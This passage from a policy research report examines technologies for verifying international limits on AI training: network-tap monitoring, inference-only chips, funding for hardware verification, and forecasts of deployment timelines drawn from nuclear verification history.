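
In his design, each state relies on its own computers, and the two sets of computers check each other:

1. Network taps between the monitored servers and the outside calculate a hash of the traffic, a short code that would change if anyone altered the data.
2. Only the hashes leave the data centre. A glass splitter sends the same signal to the host, which recalculates the hashes to make sure that the tap is not leaking anything.
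3. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random. The host has to supply the matching data to a sealed-off room in the data centre.
4. Each side's computers repeat the declared work there and judge whether it broke the rules.
5. If the two sides' computers agree, a result leaves the room in a format that the parties settled beforehand.

Both parties only have to examine parts that cannot compute, such as splitters and one-way fibre links. A splitter can be two glass fibres fused together, which is easier to authenticate than any processor. Using such parts is probably the most promising way to save time, because it avoids the problem that delayed warhead detectors the most.

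States would also need time to negotiate the guards, cameras and controlled access to the data centre that the system requires. Engineers would need to run the system for long enough to learn what ordinary faults look like, because a mismatch could come from a concealed training run, a software error or a memory cell flipped by a cosmic ray. Cankaya recognises that the system needs this testing and an agreed procedure for investigating faults. Both would be hard to complete within weeks unless states do the work before they reach an agreement.

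### The inference-only chip proposal of October 2026

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause", in which manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new AI models and make inference-only chips instead. Two of the researchers, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the idea to Nautilus, an American science magazine.

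Inference-only chips restrict operations that training needs. One version builds an approved model's structure and weights permanently into the circuits. Such chips already exist, but they have not been very attractive because developers replace their best models so often. A pause would keep the models current for longer and make the chips a better investment.

Governments would first halt production of training-capable chips and register the existing ones. Inspectors would check that the registered chips were doing only inference while manufacturers increased production of the new type. Owners would then phase out the old chips. In Mint, an Indian newspaper, Fithian, Holliday and an economist from the group write that the pause could last a decade or more.

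The argument that cheating would be difficult relies on two facts. First, only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Second, training is hard to hide. Fithian estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months.

The timetable is less certain. Engineers have to design the new chips, factories have to make them in large numbers, and someone has to confirm that they can't train a model efficiently. Until then, the pause depends on the kind of monitoring described above. Fithian says those tools are still in development and will probably take some time to become solid. A hardwired pause would therefore shorten the time states depended on monitoring devices, but they would still need the devices at the start, when the most training-capable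 chips were in use.

The ten years also depend on how quickly training becomes more efficient. If the computation needed for a given model halves every year, then after five years a run that once took 100,000 chips could finish in the same time on about 3,100. The three authors accept that more efficient algorithms would make cheating easier to hide, and note that a pause might fail without a sufficiently complete census of existing chips.

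*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a related danger in an ordinary pause, during which companies keep adding chips. If a country doubles its number of chips, a secret training run that would have taken 12 months takes six, even though neither side's AI has advanced. Stopping production of training-capable chips would remove that effect, which is a strong point in favour of the hardwired version. In the paper's scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 but don't pause until 2035. That six-year gap matches the early-2026 forecast's shortest estimate for getting tamper-proof chips widely deployed.

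Inference-only chips could still help a cheater train a new model. Developers use finished models to generate training data for new ones, so a large permitted data centre might produce the data while a small hidden one did the training. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against devoting most technical and political effort to inference checks. The alternative is to allow some training and verify that it stays within agreed limits, which is probably harder. The technology for such an agreement would need more development than the inference prototypes suggest.

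### Whether AI can speed up the engineering

AI systems can already do some of the design work. *Argus* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that specified an inference chip, wrote its circuit description and tested it in simulation, without a human writing any of those parts. The chip runs a small language model with half a billion weights. In the main test, it completed all 13,914 commands in about 1.24 billion clock cycles, producing two pieces of text. This would take about 12 seconds at the design's minimum speed of 100 million cycles a second. The chip would be far too slow for a commercial data centre but fast enough for a simple monitoring device.

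All of this took place in software. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one expert used AI to design a chip and help prove mathematically that it met its specification. The expert planned to submit the design to a shared production run that closed on 7 September 2026, with delivery expected on 12 May 2027. Faster design work would not shorten those eight months of manufacturing and shipping, and a serious fault in the first chips could mean another wait of similar length.

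The mathematical proofs may be more valuable than the faster design. If each party can check a proof with its own software, it matters less who or what wrote it. That could help with authentication, but a proof covers only the design, so an inspector would still have to establish that the factory had followed it.

If AI makes a fraction p of a project s times faster, a project of length T takes

T × (1 − p + p/s)

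Suppose a device would take five years to develop, and design, programming and simulation make up 40 percent of that time. Making those tasks ten times faster would reduce the total to 3.2 years. Even if they took no time, the project would still take three years.

AI would probably help most with the software that analyses network traffic and looks for disguised training runs. For this software, p could be much higher, and engineers can test each version without waiting for a factory. They could also use AI to search for weaknesses before an inspector relies on the device. The host could use the same tools to search a private copy of the device for weaknesses, so a device might need more testing than it would have a few years earlier.

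Agreement between the parties would be harder to speed up with AI. AI could now quickly write both versions of the British-Norwegian barrier's software, but the partners would still have to decide which one they trusted. AI would not have opened the test-ban network's closed sites either. For AI chips, it cannot replace months of observing a working data centre or persuade a government to admit foreign inspectors.

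## What the earlier systems cost and what AI verification has received

By 1970 the United States had spent about $450 million (roughly $4.5 billion in 2026 dollars) on Vela Uniform, its research programme on detecting underground nuclear tests. The best-documented round of grants for AI hardware verification came to $4.1 million. Even allowing for unpublished spending, AI verification has received far less than test-ban research did.

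### What each programme's total covers

The table adjusts past spending for US consumer price inflation. Prices have risen about tenfold since the 1960s. The figures for CORONA, the test-ban network and the IAEA are commonly cited round numbers, not audited totals. A question mark means no total is available.

| Programme | Spending at the time | What it covers | Who paid | In 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
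| CORONA | About $850 million, 1958–1972 | Development and 12 years of flights after the first pictures | US government | About $8.5 billion |
| Vela Uniform | About $450 million by 1970 | Seismology, and probably test explosions | US Defense Department | About $4.5 billion |
| Test-ban monitoring network | About $130 million a year | The whole organization, including its data centre and staff | Treaty signatories | About $130 million a year |
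| IAEA safeguards | About €150 million a year in the early 2020s | Inspections, laboratories and equipment | IAEA member states | Under $200 million a year |
| Support programmes for safeguards equipment | ? | Research and development | Individual states | ? |
| Warhead research | ? | Detectors, information barriers and exercises | Mainly the United States and Britain | ? |

Most of CORONA's total went to operating the system, because every flight used up a rocket and a satellite. Spread over about 130 launches, $850 million is $6.5 million per launch. At that rate, the 14 launches up to the first pictures would have cost about $90 million, or $1 billion in 2026 dollars. This estimate is rough, because early flights probably cost more than later ones and the quoted total might leave out the Thor rockets, as the project's first budget did. Still, $1 billion is a fairer comparison for an AI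 prototype than $8.5 billion.

Vela Uniform spent most of its money on research. In 1959 the Berkner panel proposed spending $18 million a year on seismology, or about $200 million in 2026 dollars. The seismic budget fell by 74 percent between 1970 and 1979, but prices almost doubled over the same period, so the real cut was about 86 percent.

The IAEA's budget understates what its equipment cost to develop, because member states paid separately for much of that work, including work on the NGSS camera and the enrichment monitor. An AI inspectorate that budgeted only for buying and installing devices would also leave out the cost of developing them.

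The cost of warhead verification research is even harder to add up. The money went to weapons laboratories in several countries, which also did a lot of other work, and the United States paid for Russia's AVNG system as well. One of the few clues to what an exercise cost is Plant's view that repeating LETTERPRESS would have been too expensive for the British programme.

### Why upkeep overtakes construction

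The balance of spending on the test-ban network has changed as the system has aged. The CTBTO once certified dozens of facilities a year, but now it mostly rebuilds old ones.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a station costs c to build and lasts L years, and that running it costs a fraction r of c each year. The average yearly upkeep, including the eventual replacement, is c(r + 1/L). Total upkeep equals the original cost after

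t = 1/(r + 1/L)

years. If a station lasts 20 years and costs 5 percent of its price to run (both invented figures), upkeep catches up after 10 years and reaches three times the construction cost after 30. A network of about 290 stations with that lifetime would need 15 replacements a year. The CTBTO finished 13 rebuilding projects in 2025, although some of these probably replaced only part of a station.

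Upkeep could overtake the original cost sooner for a monitor attached to AI chips. If the monitor had to be replaced with the servers every four years, and running costs were again 5 percent a year, this would happen after little more than three years. Designers could delay it by making the trusted part of the monitor fit several generations of server.

Upkeep is also easy to underfund, because a system keeps working for a while after its budget stops growing. At 3 percent inflation, the CTBTO's current budget freeze reduces the purchasing power of its $130 million budget by about $4 million in the first year. That is about as much as the whole AI grant round of 2024.

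### The 2024 grants for FlexHEG

That round paid for research on the FlexHEG, the secure processor and enclosure meant to monitor an AI chip. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists $2.7 million from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian investor, $1 million from the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk non-profit, and $0.4 million from the entrepreneur Blake Borgeson. The organisers had expected to give $1 million to $4 million.

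| Recipient | Recommended grant |
|---|---|
| Earendil (two projects) | $1,342,000 |
| Amodo Design | $1,229,000 |
| University of Southern California | $512,000 |
| TamperSec | $461,000 |
| Oregon State University | $271,000 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | $233,000 |
| Mila, a Canadian AI institute | $29,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $22,000 |

About three quarters of the recommended money was for three companies. The Survival and Flourishing Fund warned that some of the recommended grants might fall through for practical reasons. Longterm Wiki, a site that compiles grant records, lists another $500,000 from Tallinn in 2024 for the company Saturn Data to work on FlexHEG prototypes, which would bring the documented total to about $4.6 million.

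Four million dollars would employ only one to eight senior AI engineers for a year at the salaries that Andersson Sundén and colleagues give.

### Later funding

In 2025 Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, invited applications for research on verification features in AI hardware. Its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* put total expected funding at $2 million to $10 million and favoured devices that could be in use within one to five years, particularly ones that owners could add to existing Nvidia chips. The call has closed, but it is unclear how much Longview awarded.

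Longview was also prepared to pay people to break the devices. It suggested dedicated attack teams, closed competitions for vetted experts and competitions open to anyone. The devices were mainly meant to guard against a "covert" cheat, who will break a rule only if there is a good chance of escaping notice. Longview thought that an "overt" adversary, such as a rival state that did not mind being caught, could probably defeat any device in its own hands. Devices designed for covert cheats would therefore need to be backed by inspections and diplomatic penalties.

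A companion post, Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, raised the possibility of a new organisation devoted to FlexHEG. It would start with $2 million to $10 million and aim for working devices in two to three years. That schedule is ambitious compared with the British-Norwegian information barrier's, which was designed for a much simpler task and was still a research tool after nine years.

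Some private funding is hard to trace. Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund supported 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025, whose work ranged from engineering to advocacy. Longview offers the list of payments to people considering donating more than $100,000.

AI verification has started to receive public money, though the amounts are not always clear. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes work by Amodo and Lucid Computing, including a testbed that Lucid runs with racks of Nvidia H100 servers. A government-funded team attacks the equipment, decides how to test it and publishes the results even when they are unfavourable. Both companies have an interest in attracting more money to the field, but paying an outside team to publish failures is a good use of a small budget, and many of the nuclear devices were never tested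 this way.

ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research, has a programme called *Scaling Trust* with nearly £50 million to help AI agents coordinate securely with each other. The programme is not about chips, but some of its basic work on security could be useful for AI hardware verification. Counting the whole sum would make the field's funding look about ten times larger than the documented grants.

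### The Institute for Progress proposals

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The following month Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) proposed ways to develop such tools in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

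The main proposal is an AI Verification Consortium of companies, philanthropists and government. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's centre for testing AI, would lead it jointly with industry. The consortium would decide what verification has to show and by when, then give grants and coordinate the projects. The Institute for Progress says no organisation is responsible for making sure these technologies are ready when governments need them, and estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on them.

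The proposals come with few budgets:

| Proposal | Published figures |
|---|---|
| Consortium | None for the consortium. CAISI as a whole should get at least $84 million a year |
| Hardware testbeds | Over $3 million for one rack-scale system, perhaps tens of millions for an ideal cluster |
| Prizes | None. An earlier cryptography competition paid out more than $4 million |
| Fully verifiable data centre | None |
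| Research by government agencies | None reserved for verification. One possible source has $1.5 billion over ten years for many kinds of research |

The testbeds address a shortage of AI servers for testing. Engineers need to attach devices to real servers, tamper with them and sometimes break them, but a single server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The entire FlexHEG round would have bought one rack-scale system and left about $1 million for everything else. The Institute for Progress wants AI and cloud companies to donate the hardware, which would reduce the cash needed and let several teams share the equipment.

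Small prizes would go to whoever solved a well-defined problem. One such problem could be determining whether a data centre is training a model from its power and temperature readings. This may be easy if the operator isn't hiding anything, so the prize would have to reward methods that still work when the training is disguised.

Another candidate is faster cryptographic proofs of AI work. The earlier competition, ZPrize, produced average speedups of 2.3 to 11.3 times, depending on the category, and 150 times in the best case. That is a good return on $4 million, but the experimental proofs described earlier took over a million times as long as the AI work itself, so even a 150-fold improvement would leave them almost 7,000 times slower than that work.

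In the larger competition, teams would try to cheat each other. Each would get a small cluster, drawing perhaps less than a megawatt, and a budget for building monitoring devices. The teams would make mock agreements, such as one to run finished models but not train new ones. They could win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected or for proving that another team had broken it.

This would correct a weakness of the warhead exercises, in which friendly hosts sometimes made poor procedures look adequate. But the Institute for Progress accepts that contestants could not match a major intelligence service, and that attacking the equipment would probably not reveal whether someone could blackmail an employee. It therefore wants experts to look for such weaknesses on paper as well.

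The verifiable data centre would test whether the parts work together at a reasonable cost. The consortium would agree on a complete design, build a series of pilots and have intelligence agencies look for ways around the checks. This is probably the most useful proposal for estimating deployment costs, since a device that works on one rack may be too slow or too hard to maintain across a building.

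For the government research, the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, would pay for complete prototypes. The Institute for Progress cites Vela as the precedent and describes it as a project to verify the 1963 partial test-ban treaty, although Vela started four years before that treaty. The National Science Foundation would fund basic science, possibly through its X-Labs programme, where verification would have to compete with other subjects for $1.5 billion over ten years.

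The consortium could start with private money alone, but the Institute for Progress thinks government leadership will probably be crucial for getting rival companies to cooperate. It is unclear whether anyone has funded the consortium since August.

The plan's weakest point is that an American government role might make other governments less confident in the technology. The Institute for Progress recognises this but concludes that starting quickly probably matters more than international support. That may be right for testbeds and analysis software, but starting without that support is riskier for a device that China would have to authenticate, because a finished American design might need to be redone with Chinese engineers. The institute also recommends that the two governments begin discussing which technologies they would use. Doing so before the designs are settled could save more time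 than a larger grant would.

### How large the gap is

If Longview awarded the full $10 million, grants for AI hardware verification since 2024 would total about $15 million. The Berkner panel proposed annual spending on seismology alone worth about 13 times that total.

The true gap is smaller because the documented grants leave out a lot of spending. Fifty researchers at $200,000 each would cost $10 million a year, so other employers must be paying some of them. Companies fund their own security research, and intelligence agencies might have secret programmes. Nvidia has also spent money on features that verification could use, such as Confidential Computing, much as CORONA used the Thor missile, which the air force had already paid for. CORONA would have taken much longer without Thor, although it would be wrong to count the missile's whole cost as spending on CORONA.

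After correcting for all this, AI verification would probably have received less money than the earlier systems. It has had enough for components and small demonstrations, but a year of funding at Vela's level would pay for several ideal testbeds and the staff to use them.

### Why the totals do not show that money buys speed

Seismology offers the best evidence that money helps. Its funding rose about 25-fold after the Berkner panel's report, and a new worldwide network detected a Soviet test within three years. But the network used fairly conventional instruments, and a similar funding increase might do less for tamper-proof chips, which still need research.

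Comparing whole programmes is much less informative. Governments spend most on the projects they want most, and those projects also get senior officials' attention and permission to fail. CORONA had all of these, so we can't tell from its cost what the money alone achieved. A project can also become expensive because it is slow. The test-ban organization has had to pay staff and replace old stations for decades, which did not make the network finish sooner.

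The smaller sums support the same conclusion. FlexHEG's developers showed their first prototype at about the time the grant round was ending, so the grants can hardly have paid for it. In seismology, the small Norwegian array began with spare equipment while American research budgets were falling. The American test cavity, by contrast, went over budget before construction began.

More money would help AI verification most where teams are waiting for something they could buy, such as servers, engineers or an independent attack team. It would help much less where another government has to agree. For example, a larger construction budget would not open the test-ban network's closed sites.

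## Forecasting from the past cases

*Can hardware save us from software*, the early-2026 forecast for AI hardware verification, bases its odds for several policy scenarios largely on intuition because it found no clear trends or base rates. The dates of earlier verification technologies can supply a rough base rate, though from very few cases.

### How reference-class forecasting works

The method of asking how long similar projects usually last comes from *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), a report for the American Defense Department. Kahneman and Tversky noticed that planners concentrate on the details of their own project and underestimate how long it will take, which they called the planning fallacy. Some delay is probable even when each particular delay is unlikely. If ten independent problems each have a 10 percent chance of occurring, there is a 65 percent chance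 of at least one. Adding some slack rarely corrects the error, because people stay too close to their first estimate.

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, recounts Kahneman's experience on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The team estimated that it needed 18 to 30 months. When then asked how long comparable teams had taken from the same stage, the team's curriculum expert recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

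The expert's answer was useful because he compared similar projects, counted the years from the same stage and included the teams that gave up. If he had left those teams out, he would have forecast seven to ten years and missed a large risk of failure.

Flyvbjerg also distinguishes honest optimism from deliberate underestimates by people who want a project approved. People raising money for AI verification have a reason to promise short schedules, although there is no evidence that the published estimates are dishonest. Past durations help whether an estimate is honestly optimistic or deliberately low, because they do not depend on anyone's promises.

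In *Reference class forecasting*, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues reviewed 61 articles on the method. It usually did better than conventional forecasting, mostly in construction, where there are many similar projects. In one comparison, it did better only when the past projects closely resembled the new one. But requiring close resemblance leaves fewer cases to use, which is a serious problem for verification technology because there are only about a dozen cases, ranging from a seal to a satellite.

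For novel products, Kahneman and Tversky suggest comparing overruns instead of total durations. That might suit verification technology, but few of the original schedules are available. CORONA's managers allowed 14 months from the April 1958 proposal to the first launch, and the first picture came 28 months after the proposal.

### How long each stage took

The table gives the years between milestones, rounded. Where we know only the latest possible date for a milestone, we use that date. The metal cap, COBRA and EOSS seals are missing because there is no record of when their funding began. For the INF Treaty's neutron detector, we assume that work began when the governments signed the treaty in 1987.

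| Technology | Funding to prototype | Prototype to approval | Approval to planned scale | Funding to planned scale | What took longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF neutron detector | Under 2 | Under 2 | ? | ? | Unclear |
| VACOSS seal | 3 | 8 or more | 17 or less | 11–28 | Probably engineering |
| Field Verifiable Passive Seal | 2 | 2 | Over 1 | Over 5 | Engineering (a 7-year search for a design before funding) |
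| MIVS camera | 1–3 | 1 | ? | ? | Probably engineering |
| DCM-14 camera | 5 | 1–4 | 3–6 | 12 | Engineering or deployment |
| NGSS camera | 6 | 3 | 6 (planned) | 15 (planned) | Engineering or deployment |
| OLEM | ? | 1 | ? | ? | Science or waiting for a use |
| Test-ban network | 36 | 1 | 30 so far | 67 so far | Waiting for a treaty |
| CORONA | 2.5 | 12 | Reached 9 years before approval | 5 | Waiting for a treaty |
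| Los Alamos six-attribute system | ? | Not reached | – | Not reached | Waiting for a use |
| AVNG | 4–8 | Not reached | – | Not reached | Joint trust and waiting for a treaty |
| TRIS | 2 | Not reached after 25 | – | Not reached | Joint trust and waiting for a treaty |
| British-Norwegian barrier | 2 | Not reached | – | Not reached | Joint trust and waiting for a treaty |

Apart from the test-ban network, every device with a known start date had a prototype within about eight years of funding, and most took three years or less. The large differences were in how long devices took to go from prototype to use. Host countries had already accepted IAEA inspections, so most of the time for the agency's seals and cameras went into engineering and installation. Warhead detectors worked in the laboratory almost as quickly, but no two governments have approved one for a treaty.

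Basic science was not clearly the longest stage for any of these technologies, though it might have been for OLEM, whose concept was 31 years old by the time of the field trial. In seismology, the treaty came long after the science was good enough. A successful prototype of an AI verification device is therefore weak evidence that inspectors will soon be able to use it. Tamper-proof chips could be an exception, because they still depend on unsolved research problems.

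### An estimate from all the cases

Suppose the device is a network tap in a tamper-indicating case. Technicians can add it to existing servers and, as Cankaya proposes for his system, build it from parts already on sale. The count runs from the first large grants in late 2024 until the device is working in most of the data centres that an agreement covers.

Ten of the past cases have enough dates for a comparison. Four reached their planned scale:

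- CORONA, after 5 years
- the DCM-14 camera, after 12
- the NGSS camera, after 15, if the IAEA kept to its schedule
- the VACOSS seal, after 11 to 28.

The new passive seal and the test-ban network are still unfinished, and the four warhead devices never gained approval. If the success rate of the past cases applied directly to the AI device, it would have a 40 percent chance of reaching planned scale.

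The four finished cases took a median of 11.5 to 13.5 years, depending on how VACOSS is counted. If AI hardware verification is finished at all, that median would put it in 2036 to 2038, and the full range of 5 to 28 years would put it between 2029 and 2052. There is no median for all ten cases, because fewer than half have finished.

Kahneman and Tversky would then adjust the result for what is known about this particular device. Their correction is

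estimate = M + r(I − M)

where M is the typical value for the past cases, I is the expert's own estimate, and r measures how well such experts predict outcomes, from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfectly). They use an average for M, but a median is safer here because one very slow project could dominate an average. A rough value for r is 2p − 1, where p is how often an expert could correctly say which of two projects would finish first.

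The early-2026 forecast gave 3 to 8 years for devices added to existing machines. Its midpoint is 5.5 years from early 2026, or about 7 years from the grants of late 2024. If M is 12.5 and experts would order 70 percent of pairs correctly, r is 0.4 and the corrected estimate is

12.5 + 0.4 × (7 − 12.5) = 10.3 years

or early 2035. At 80 percent it would be 9.2 years, or early 2034. Nobody has a record of forecasts in this field from which to calculate p, so both percentages are guesses.

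Expert knowledge shifts the middle of the range much more than it narrows the range. Under standard statistical assumptions, the width is multiplied by √(1 − r²). When r is 0.4, this factor is 0.92, so the 23-year range would still be 21 years wide. Kahneman and Tversky warn that sparse data make the extremes unreliable, so this range could still be too narrow.

### How easily the answer moves

Each row of this table makes one change to the calculation, before any correction for expert opinion.

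| Change | Median of the finished cases |
|---|---|
| None | 11.5–13.5 years |
| Leave out CORONA, which no host had to accept | 12–15 years |
| Add the neutron detector, at 2 years | 11–12 years |
| Add the neutron detector and MIVS, at 2 and 5 years | 8–8.5 years |
| Count from the first prototype, not from funding | 7.5–8 years |

The durations for the neutron detector and MIVS are guesses, because it is unclear when either reached its planned scale. Adding both causes a large drop because the median then falls between 5 years and 11 or 12, where there are no cases.

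The forecast depends just as much on the starting point. If the FlexHEG device of November 2024 counts as a first working prototype, the forecast moves from 2036–2038 to about 2032. The device was only an early demonstration, though, so it probably should not count.

Some forecasters give more weight to the past projects that most resemble the new one. For a network tap, these are probably the two digital cameras, which also sign data at the point of capture inside the host's building. Giving the cameras more weight leads to a forecast of 12 to 15 years.

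### Cases with a deadline or top priority

Only four cases qualify. CORONA took 5 years to reach its planned scale. The neutron detector took about 2 years to be approved under a treaty that the governments had already signed. The IAEA installed OLEM 6 months after the Iran deal and about 15 months after scientists reported its field trial. The fourth, the LANYARD satellite, was cancelled.

Three successes in four is a much better record than four in ten, and the times suggest 2 to 5 years from funding. But OLEM and the neutron detector were needed only in small numbers. After approving the DCM-14 cameras, the IAEA took another 3 to 6 years to install them widely. Adding that to the neutron detector's 2 years gives 5 to 8 years for an AI device, or 2031 to 2034 if a priority programme began in late 2026. This is slightly longer than the "few years" that *Mechanisms to Verify International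 Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates for robust methods if a national government made them a priority.

This estimate is even more fragile than the one from all the cases. CORONA is the only priority project with a date for reaching planned scale. Counting OLEM from its 1983 concept would change its time from six months to 32 years. Governments may also set deadlines mainly for devices that are nearly ready, as OLEM was. If so, the deadlines explain less of the speed.

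None of these projects faced all the difficulties of the AI device at once. CORONA had no host to satisfy, the neutron detector was simple, and the first OLEM installation was small. An AI device would need a rival's consent, programmable parts and thousands of units. The 5-to-8-year estimate therefore assumes that the two sides can learn to trust the device about as quickly as they did the neutron detector. The British-Norwegian barrier suggests this is optimistic.

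### Why the base rate is unreliable

The ten cases are not independent. No treaty needed any of the four warhead devices, so they are closer to one failure than to four. Counting them as one raises the success rate from 40 to 57 percent. Three of the four successes are not independent either, because they were all IAEA devices, with the same customer and with hosts who were used to inspections.

Survivorship bias makes the success rate look too high. People write histories of satellites that worked, but an abandoned prototype may leave only a conference paper. The ceramic seal from Sandia and Savannah River is one such prototype, and there are probably others that nobody has written about.

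A forecaster who mistakes political delay for technical difficulty biases the comparison the other way. The test-ban network's 36 years from funding to prototype are the clearest example. A planner who wants to know when an AI device will be in use should include such delays, because they could happen again, but they are little help in deciding how many engineers to hire.

A pessimistic base rate can also lead to bad decisions. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank. Screening them with reference-class forecasts would have stopped some dams that lost money and some that were worth building. A 40 percent chance of success might be unacceptable for a dam, but it is quite good for a monitoring device that costs a few million dollars to develop and could make an agreement possible.

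### Whether weak systems grow into strong ones

These estimates all cover the time until the full system is in place, but states could start using an incomplete one much sooner. Baker found that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems followed a weaker one, and he recommends starting AI verification the same way.

There is some evidence that the early systems helped bring about the later ones. According to a history that Baker quotes, negotiators believed that states would not accept more ambitious safeguards until they had experience with the first ones. Early on, states would have regarded unannounced inspections as a violation of their sovereignty, but these later became an important part of the IAEA's work. The United States and the Soviet Union likewise allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones.

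But Baker started with the strong systems and looked back at their histories. To test his argument properly, we would have to start with the weak systems and count how many improved. Some did not. The American-Russian arms treaty of 2002 had no verification measures of its own, although the START I treaty of 1991 had an extensive system. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets states demand inspections of suspicious sites, but Baker and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had ever carried one out.

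Weak verification systems can also stay weak for a long time. The safeguards agreements of the early 1970s gave the IAEA little power to find secret facilities. Baker reports several explanations from experts: negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find such facilities, thought most states could not build them, and considered wider access politically impossible. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities under these agreements. States began to fix this weakness only after the discoveries in Iraq in 1991, and did not agree on a model for the stronger agreements until 1997.

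Some improvements came faster because the IAEA already had the authority to make them. After 1991 it began taking environmental samples, which its existing agreements allowed. An early AI agreement could similarly let inspectors add new instruments by majority vote, even if it started with only power meters and a register of chips.

A 20-year gap would be far more dangerous for AI, because a developer can train a prohibited model in months. Baker's argument is therefore good support for early systems that add to intelligence agencies' existing work or check a modest limit, but much weaker support for giving up other protections because an incomplete system is in place. The IAEA's practice in states that have only the older type of agreement is a useful precedent. It reports on the declared material but does not claim that there are no secret facilities.
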